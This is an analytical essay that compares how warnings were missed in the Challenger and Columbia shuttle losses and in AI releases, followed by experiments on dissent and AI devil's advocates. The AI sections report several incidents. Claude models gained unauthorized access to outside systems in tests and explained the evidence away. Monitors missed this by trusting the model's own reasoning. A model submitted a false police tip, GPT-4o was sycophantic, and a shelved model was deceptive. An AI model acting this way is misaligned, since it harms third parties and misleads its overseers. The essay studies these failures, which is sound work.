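A fault that a hurried reviewer misses may stay hidden until something goes wrong and investigators work out who knew what. Two of the best-documented cases are the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what they had missed.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

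Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets because a pair of rubber O-rings failed to seal it. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised its work.

People at both organizations already knew that the seals were a problem. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a flight came back with a damaged secondary ring, NASA declared the seal problem a launch constraint, meaning that it should block launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior officials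 who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the afternoon of January 27, strong winds forced NASA to put off the launch until 9:38 the next morning. Managers asked everyone to report any obstacle to the new time, and nobody mentioned the O-rings. Thiokol's engineers then learned that the temperature would fall to about 22°F overnight. Cold hardens rubber, so the rings might be too slow to close the gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. On the coldest earlier flight, with the O-rings at 53°F, more soot had blown past the first ring than on any other.

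That evening Thiokol's engineers presented their case by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Someone objected that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more soot had got past on the colder flight, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. People at the launch site heard Mulloy ask whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the commission that he might have used some of those words, but probably not over the line to Utah.

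Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used a sketch and photographs to argue against launching, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch, though by Boisjoly's account no engineer in the room had supported it. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

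Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the temperature data were "not totally conclusive" but pointed in the wrong direction. Inconclusive data would normally have delayed a launch, but this one went ahead because the engineers had to prove danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, noted that the engineers could not have met this standard even with perfect foresight. Five of the six joints held the next morning, so a proof that cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

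The engineers might have made a stronger case with data they already had. Much of the argument about temperature focused on two flights, the cold one and the one at 75°F. Nobody on the call compared the damage across all 24 earlier flights. The commission later did, and found heat damage on all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

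Managers higher up then heard little or nothing about the disagreement. Later that night Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned the shuttle program's manager about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought the O-ring issue was one for his own level to handle, and that he and his colleagues had resolved it. At 5 a.m. Marshall's director heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed to launch. Four of the most senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

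### Groupthink or accepted risk

In 1989 Esser and Lindoerfer tested whether groupthink could explain the decision to launch. They coded statements in the commission's report as positive or negative instances of groupthink and found twice as many positive as negative. The ratio rose in the 24 hours before launch.

Aldag and Fuller were not convinced. The study had no ordinary decisions for comparison, and Esser and Lindoerfer conceded that their evidence might fit any theory of poor decision-making. No statement in the report mentioned cohesion, which Janis considered necessary for groupthink. The rise before launch might only show a group settling on an answer, as most groups do when they have to decide. The text itself is also a problem, because the commission was explaining a decision it considered flawed and so had reason to quote the testimony that showed the flaws.

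That testimony fits groupthink only in part. Boisjoly and Thompson stated their doubts openly and repeatedly, and Hardy recalled that anyone who wanted to speak could. The silence at the end looks more like self-censorship, and it allowed Reinartz to report a unanimity that did not exist. But Boisjoly said he stayed silent because he had had his say and managers were entitled to decide. He was respecting a rule about who makes decisions rather than protecting a friendly group. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, which is closer to the politics in Aldag and Fuller's model than to anything in Janis's.

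The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that the people involved were mostly following the rules. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers analyzed the damage, concluded that enough margin remained and formally accepted the risk. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On the evening before the launch, the same rules required numbers, but Boisjoly had only an observation he could not quantify.

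Her account explains the years before the launch better than groupthink does. The program's manager testified that Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never reached him through the anomaly-tracking system, without anyone having to hide it. Her account is less convincing about the half hour in which Thiokol changed its mind. Lund described making engineers prove danger as a departure from normal practice, and Marshall's managers had just rejected the engineers' case with unusual force.

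The explanations lead to different remedies. If Vaughan is right, a more polite teleconference would probably have ended the same way, because the engineers would still have had no numbers. If customer pressure was decisive, Hardy could have changed the outcome by asking what Thiokol needed to know and how long it would take to find out. He had already said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

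### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.9 seconds after liftoff and hit the left wing. The damaged shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but cameras recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Because the shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the damage as something to fix by replacing tiles between flights. The board described this change with Vaughan's phrase.

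In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off another shuttle's tank and damaged a booster. Photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from that part of the tank this way. This time they instead asked for a study due after the next launch, and later moved the due date past Columbia's flight.

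NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The board estimated that foam was lost on about one flight in ten. The safety office had left out earlier losses, included a part of the tank where no one had ever seen foam come off, and counted flights without pictures as flights without losses.

NASA was also under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, to keep the support of the White House and Congress. Meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack. Several senior managers told the board there was no undue pressure, but employees said there was, and the board believed the employees. It concluded only that the date "may have begun to influence"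 decisions, including the one about the October foam loss.

Analysts found the strike on film the day after Columbia's launch, but none of the cameras showed what it had done to the wing. They asked a manager to arrange for the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager made a similar request on behalf of engineers assessing the damage. The same day, Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the engineers' team, asked by email, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent the email through his own department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took it as a request for something the engineers wanted but the mission didn't need.

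The next morning the military began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They all said no, but she did not ask the team analyzing the strike. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

According to notes the board obtained, Ham said the program had dropped the matter because it could do nothing about any damage it saw. Janis and Mann would call this lack of hope a condition for defensive avoidance. The board later described a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home. A trusted expert on the shuttle's tiles had told managers that foam could cause only minor damage, so a simpler explanation may be that they felt no conflict.

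Soon after the cancellation, Ham sent an email that fits either reading. She asked two colleagues whether they could say that foam was too light to ever endanger the shuttle. One of them, Lambert Austin, answered "NO" that afternoon and explained how foam could cause a catastrophe.

Meanwhile, the engineers estimated the damage with a formula called Crater. NASA's contractors had tested it on debris of up to three cubic inches, and this piece of foam measured about 1,200. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted the result because the formula had overestimated damage in the earlier tests, although those tests had used only small pieces. This was the opposite of automation bias, because the engineers explained away the formula's warning.

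At a management meeting on January 24, an engineering manager summarized the analysis and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty." Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and he said yes. They did not discuss the assumptions behind the analysis. The official minutes did not mention the debris strike.

By January 27 Rocha and other engineers had accepted that the strike posed no danger to the flight, but most still wanted the photographs. Some told investigators they had not pressed harder because they feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. An engineer at another NASA center simulated landings with two flat tires. He sent his reassuring results to a wide group but his most alarming ones to only a few people.

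Managers also wanted evidence of a danger before asking for photographs, but the engineers needed the photographs to find out whether there was a danger. Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that she heard "echoes" of Challenger.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger, and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew beforehand.

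Before OpenAI releases a model, experienced staff talk to it to see how it behaves. Some of them reported that this version "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. The company weighed its experts' impressions against these results and launched, mainly because of the users' response.

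By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favor agreeable answers. The trial then measured, among other things, how users rated the updated model, and a model that had learned to please people would tend to get good ratings. The training and the trial probably shared a source of error, so the trial added less independent evidence than it seemed to.

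In OpenAI's account, the testers raised their doubt, and the decision-makers considered it but gave it too little weight. The account doesn't mention a deadline or anyone pressing the testers to keep quiet.

How serious that mistake was depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of bad updates and 20 percent of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 31 percent chance of being bad, which would surely justify a few more days of testing. If they instead feel uneasy about 60 percent of good updates, the chance falls to 13 percent. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so it had little experience to estimate these rates from.

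OpenAI changed its rules afterward. Until then, the tests that could stop a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception had mainly tracked progress. The company said it would now block a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial had gone well. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers.

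An unexplained bad impression can therefore stop a launch, which puts more of the burden of proof on those who want to release. OpenAI did not specify how strong the impression has to be, so a team in a hurry could still decide that "slightly off" is not enough.

### Anthropic's unread test records

The people in the other cases had seen a warning sign, but for months apparently nobody at Anthropic had looked for one. In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of an incident in one of its own model evaluations prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

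Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single safeguard, the setup of the test environment. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually an automated system reviewed only a sample of the records afterward.

Anthropic disclosed the three incidents on July 30, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 records. In August, while gathering material for an investigation by METR, an outside organization, staff found relevant records that the search had missed, including records of a fourth incident from January. Anthropic later reported a search of about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

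Finding the known incidents again is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that no others remain undetected. A search that misses 30 percent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The four may also have been easier to spot than any still hidden.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they believed they were in a simulation. After more thorough tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

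Anthropic found the same weakness in some of its automated monitors. Its new monitors for reviewing records after the fact would have missed the most worrying incident, because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The human analysts and the monitors both relied on the account of the model they were checking, just as the five reviewers in the release meeting relied on one summary.

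Anthropic said its search was incomplete and its diagnosis overconfident partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. This schedule pressure was unusual because the company was hurrying to admit a problem rather than launch a product. Waiting for a complete account would have left the public uninformed for longer. It might have been enough to call the July diagnosis provisional and say which records nobody had searched yet.

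Anthropic was short of checking capacity before the summer too. By the spring, it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks its models practice on, faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many warnings were false, which makes it hard to judge the reviewers. If 95 of every 100 warnings are false, even a conscientious person will come to expect the next one to be false.

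But the company sometimes put other priorities ahead of speed. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. By its own account, the company overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those that outside partners ran.

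In another incident, on July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them in October, almost twelve weeks after it was submitted. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. This limited the harm, but it also made the police unlikely to notice the mistake and complain.

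### Shorter tests and a shelved release

The AI companies don't blame a launch date in any of these accounts, but journalists have reported that launch dates limit testing. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

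The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, April 2025) reported that staff and outside testers had days to examine new models, down from several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The LessWrong commentary on Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar complaint about Anthropic's outside testers.

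Much of this reporting relies on unnamed people who may have had grievances. Fewer days also need not mean fewer tests if the tests are automated. But automated tests mostly check for faults that somebody has already thought of. In the GPT-4o update, released two weeks after Criddle's article, the automated tests looked good, but people who had spent time with the model rightly suspected a problem. Short schedules are most likely to cut that kind of open-ended testing, though nothing OpenAI published shows that this happened here.

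OpenAI also provides a counterexample, in which safety concerns outweighed a planned release date in a highly competitive market. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

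The rules that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update may have contributed to the decision to stop the release. The timing fits, but the reports do not establish the connection. The finding was also easier to act on than a vague impression, because the model had failed tests against a stated standard. Thiokol's engineers and OpenAI's expert testers had no such test result. The case therefore shows that a clear test result can stop a release, but it does not show whether one tester's unease would be enough.

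### Which pressures the cases show

| Case | Social pressure | Schedule pressure | Missing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Strong evidence: a customer rejected its contractor's advice, and managers overruled the engineers | Some evidence: a launch the next morning and Mulloy's remark about April | Nobody compared temperature and damage across all flights |
| Columbia | Some evidence: engineers feared ridicule and stopped asking | Strong evidence before the flight, weaker evidence during it | Nobody photographed the wing or tested the formula on large debris |
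| GPT-4o update | None reported | None reported | No test for sycophancy |
| Anthropic's security tests | None reported | Some evidence: haste to disclose, and training environments that outpaced vetting | Most test records went unread |
| False police tip | None reported | None reported | The submission went unreported for almost twelve weeks |

The difference between the shuttles and the AI companies may lie partly in the sources. The shuttle investigators questioned witnesses and published private emails, in enough detail to show who asked whom for a photograph. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about themselves, and neither published a record of who argued what before its decisions. If a manager had told a GPT-4o tester to stop complaining, OpenAI might well have left it out of its account, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that nothing like this happened.

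Pressure can also cause a check to be missing. NASA lacked photographs of Columbia's wing because a manager cancelled them, whereas OpenAI apparently lacked a sycophancy test because nobody had yet added one to the release process. Telling OpenAI's staff to speak up would not have produced that test, though giving more weight to the testers who did speak up could have helped.

Schedule pressure is the hardest of the three to establish. Mason told the Challenger commission that the remarks from Marshall had little effect on his thinking. Columbia's managers may have been thinking about the space station or may have believed that foam was harmless, and they would have cancelled the photographs either way. The clearest evidence of schedule pressure is a decision that changes a date or a category to keep a launch on time, such as NASA's choice to let two shuttles fly before the study of the October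 foam loss was due.

### Hindsight and the choice of failures

Hindsight may have shaped some of the shuttle testimony. Marshall's director told the Challenger commission that he would have objected if he had known what the engineers thought, and the launch director said he would not have launched. They may have been right about what they would have done, but they testified after the shuttle was destroyed. On January 27 they would have heard that some engineers were worried, that the data were inconclusive and that 24 earlier flights had come back safely. Even the 1-in-300 calculation relies on hindsight, because it tests the one factor that turned out to matter. If the shuttle had failed for another reason, investigators might have found a different pattern in the same records.

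Studying only failures also hides whether harm is more common after an overruled objection. Suppose a company makes 200 releases and overrules an engineer's objection before 40 of them. Two of those 40 cause serious harm, as do two of the other 160, so the risk is four times as high after an overruled objection. Now suppose the company had instead overruled objections before 100 releases, and that two of those and two of the other 100 caused serious harm. The risk would then be the same with or without an overruled objection. In either case, an investigator who studied only the four harmful releases would find an overruled objection in half of them. Telling the two cases apart requires data on the uneventful releases, and hardly anyone writes reports about those.

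The available records can mislead even within one investigation. The Columbia board noticed that five of the seven known losses of foam from one part of the tank had happened on Columbia's flights, although Columbia had flown only 28 of the 113 missions. The board decided that this apparent pattern, which NASA seemed to have missed, probably arose because Columbia had carried a suitable camera for longer than most other shuttles, so more of its losses were known. The difference in cameras explains a good part of the pattern. If losses fell at random across all missions, Columbia would have five or more of the seven about 1 percent of the time, or about 5 percent of the time if only missions with usable pictures are counted.

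Studying near misses partly avoids both problems, because the outcome was good and people had less reason to assign blame. In 1988 debris hit the shuttle Atlantis during launch, and Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robotic arm. Atlantis landed safely with a missing tile, perhaps only because a thick aluminum plate lay underneath. Columbia had no such arm on its last flight, but managers turned down photographs that could have been used instead. The comparison suggests NASA had become less inclined to look for damage, although two flights under different managers cannot establish why.

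The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra presents the opposite difficulty. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the model would have done after release, so the decision may have prevented serious harm or delayed a product that would have caused little trouble. A company that stops a launch rarely gets the kind of proof that an accident provides, so good decisions to stop are harder to recognize and learn from.

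## Experiments that test remedies

Researchers have tested several remedies in experiments, where good decisions are easier to recognize. Most of the remedies either increase disagreement in a discussion or make people think before they accept an AI system's answer.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

Janis wanted someone to play devil's advocate at every meeting. The role is easy to assign and should protect the person who plays it, since everyone knows she is objecting on instruction. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the technique as finding that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. This is encouraging, but a person who reads a critique alone doesn't have to discuss it with colleagues who have already made up their minds.

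Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that devil's advocacy also improved decisions in groups with a hidden profile, where members hold different facts and must pool them to find the best option. They warned that the benefit may shrink when the profile is more strongly hidden, and recommended the method only for teams that already value critical thinking and constructive conflict. Teams without those values probably need it more. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a counterplan built on opposing assumptions. Among 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

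Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, doubted that a role player could replace someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared the two. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw preprogrammed arguments attributed to three other people. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some conditions the third argued for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in participants' thinking came from what they believed about the person making them.

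Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. One possible reason was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really believed. In their own experiment, they therefore compared authentic dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion was unknown. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three, including the devil's advocate who believed the assigned position.

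In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that sincere disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. A release team that hears a devil's advocate list the risks of launching may feel it has dealt with the objections and become more confident. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) also found that real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from seeking only information that supported their view, and that confidence was part of the reason.

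In the release review, the chair would probably learn more by asking the fifth reviewer what she saw than by assigning a colleague to oppose the launch. But if all five reviewers have read only the summary and believe it, there is no authentic dissenter to ask, and a devil's advocate may be better than having no one oppose the launch.

### Disagreement before the discussion

Authentic disagreement can help a group even when no member initially prefers the right choice. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave students a pilot-selection task with the same structure as the one Zercher and colleagues used to study AI members. Each student memorized part of the information and privately chose a candidate. The experimenters then used these choices to form groups of three, and told each group that one candidate was clearly best and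 that each member knew something the others didn't.

| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different candidates, none of them the best | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different candidates, one of them the best | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Comparison groups in which everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Having something to argue about seems to have helped groups succeed, but whether all three members disagreed or two agreed against one made no difference. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They also mentioned more of the facts, 71 percent compared with 54 percent, and repeated them about twice as often. One group whose members agreed from the start mentioned no facts before choosing.

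Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit, but they tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, which did not always make their preferences differ. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by using members' stated preferences, but they could not assign those preferences at random, so students who preferred the best candidate despite misleading facts may also have been more persistent or persuasive. The gain from disagreement when nobody was right only just reached statistical significance (p = .044), and about three quarters of those groups still chose badly.

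If a release team can only launch or not launch, and one of these is right, then whenever members disagree, at least one of them already favors the right option. With more options, such as a staged launch or a launch without refunds, members can disagree and all be wrong. A company could try to produce authentic disagreement by giving each reviewer different raw records to read before the meeting. A reviewer who then objected would have her own evidence, unlike a devil's advocate.

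### An AI devil's advocate

A company could also assign the role of devil's advocate to an AI system, which has no reputation or friendships to protect. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this after the team's earlier study found that groups followed AI predictions more than individuals did. In the experiment, 350 online workers in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each worker recorded a prediction, saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group and then made a final prediction. The majority of the final predictions became the group's answer.

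The researchers had left Black defendants with few prior offenses out of RiskComp's training data. In the pool of cases from which they drew the tasks, RiskComp was right on 37.5 percent of the cases involving such defendants and 62.5 percent of the others. This difference let them test whether a devil's advocate helps most where the AI is least reliable.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one based on GPT-3.5, which opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the view most members started with. It either asked three short questions at the start or took part throughout, replying to members who defended the position it opposed.

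Only the devil's advocate that opposed RiskComp and took part throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one (p = .047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score is at most about 0.5, so this is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a case in eight. The researchers compared four versions of the devil's advocate with the control groups, and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests.

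None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The improvement came mainly from the kinds of cases RiskComp was trained on, although groups most needed protection in other cases. The devil's advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about which defendants were missing from RiskComp's training data, so it could raise general doubts but not identify the actual weakness. An AI system that challenges a release summary would probably have the same problem unless it could read the raw test records.

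A devil's advocate can oppose either the AI or the majority, but the choice matters only when the two disagree. If all five reviewers accept the AI's summary recommending release, both versions argue against release. But if most reviewers doubt a correct summary, a devil's advocate that opposes the AI reinforces their mistake, while one that opposes the majority argues for the right answer. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the versions that opposed the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers suggest that the devil's advocate's arguments may have been unconvincing or undermined people's confidence and willingness to talk.

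The most accurate groups also gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. Constant argument may have been unpleasant even when it helped, and some of the irritation came from the AI repeating itself and asking about facts that nobody had. One participant advised the others to "Let the devil dance by its own." A company that judged this remedy by a satisfaction survey might therefore drop the version that worked best.

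### Groups with unequal power

Members of those groups had equal standing. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of three "seniors" and one "junior," who believed the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. Instructions encouraged seniors to favor the safe option and juniors to favor the bold one, and no option was objectively right. Each of the 12 groups made one decision without AI and one with a GPT-4o agent that posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

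Juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 7 when the AI took part, and their satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.1 to 5.0. Seniors were also more satisfied. Juniors' average psychological safety rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but with only 12 juniors, this increase could easily be due to chance. Greater satisfaction with a meeting is therefore weak evidence that juniors feel safer speaking in it.

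A follow-up, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), tested a more direct way of helping juniors. In half of the 24 groups, the junior could send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so nobody could tell which ones came from the junior. The seniors did not know about the private channel.

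| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was meant to make juniors safer, but they felt less safe, more marginalized and less satisfied. They typed more, but not significantly so after correction for multiple tests. Counterarguments alone again made juniors more satisfied without changing their psychological safety. The later study probably includes the 2025 study's groups and therefore doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. The juniors' safety scores with AI counterarguments have the same average and spread in both studies, and some interview quotations are nearly identical.

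Interviews suggest why the relay failed. Seniors found the AI easy to dismiss, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When they ignored a relayed message, the junior saw her own idea fail and could not defend it without revealing that it was hers, whereas she lost nothing when they ignored a counterargument the AI had written itself. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

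Neither study shows whether the AI improved decisions. In the 2026 study, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time, but there was no right answer, so the researchers could not say whether they should have. The juniors were also defending opinions that the experiment had steered them toward. The fifth reviewer has something stronger than an opinion to relay, because her colleagues can check the record themselves, no matter who mentioned it. An anonymous channel might work better for evidence like this than for opinions, especially if the chair had to answer each message, but neither experiment tested that.

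### Meetings run by a language model

An AI can also run a meeting without arguing for any option. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, first released in 2025, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 online groups of five a hidden-profile task. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, and others had either a human or a GPT-4o facilitator. The facilitators knew none of the facts and were there to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

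| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favored the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, probably because the facilitator asked quiet members by name to contribute. But they did not make better choices. The difference between 23 and 31 percent could be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, the true effect could plausibly range from a gain of about 7 percentage points to a loss of about 23, so a large benefit is unlikely.

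The middle row of the table shows where groups went wrong. The researchers counted each favorable fact a group mentioned as plus one and each unfavorable fact as minus one. By this score, many groups had heard enough to choose the best city but chose another. Their choices depended much more on the facts they had heard about the city that looked best at first than on those about the best city. A facilitator can bring out a fact, but people may still give it too little weight, and Hsu's agents had a similar difficulty.

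Members rated the AI as more distracting than a human facilitator, but they did not find the meeting more demanding or less productive with it. The AI sent seven messages of 79 words on average, while the humans sent nine messages of nine words. At 240 words a minute, reading the AI's messages would take over two minutes of a ten-minute meeting. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI compares with a professional facilitator.

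In the release review, an AI facilitator could help by asking each person by name whether she had seen anything the summary omits. The fifth reviewer might then mention the record. The team would still need a reason to investigate it instead of adding it to a list of minor drawbacks.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Getting people to talk does little for the four reviewers who have seen only the summary. One remedy is for them to look at some of the evidence and write down a judgment before reading the AI's conclusion. This gives the team information that did not come from the AI, and the written record stops people from adjusting their memory of what they thought. If their judgments differ, the team also starts with the kind of authentic disagreement that helped Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups.

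With the invented miss rates from the release review, if two of the five people search the raw records without the summary, the chance that all five miss a serious defect falls from 5.9 to about 0.7 percent. If three do, it falls to 0.24 percent, the same as for five people working without AI. The company would therefore need three careful searches instead of five, provided that those three people search the records and don't just write down a guess.

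Experiments in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice, such as those with expert quiz teams and with panels of AI advisers, have had mixed results, and none isolated the effect of answering first. Chiang and colleagues couldn't isolate it either, because all their groups answered first, including those without a devil's advocate. People may also become attached to their first answer and reject correct advice.

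### Other cognitive forcing functions

Recording a judgment first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis or have to name an alternative first. A person using AI might have to explain why its recommendation could be wrong before accepting it.

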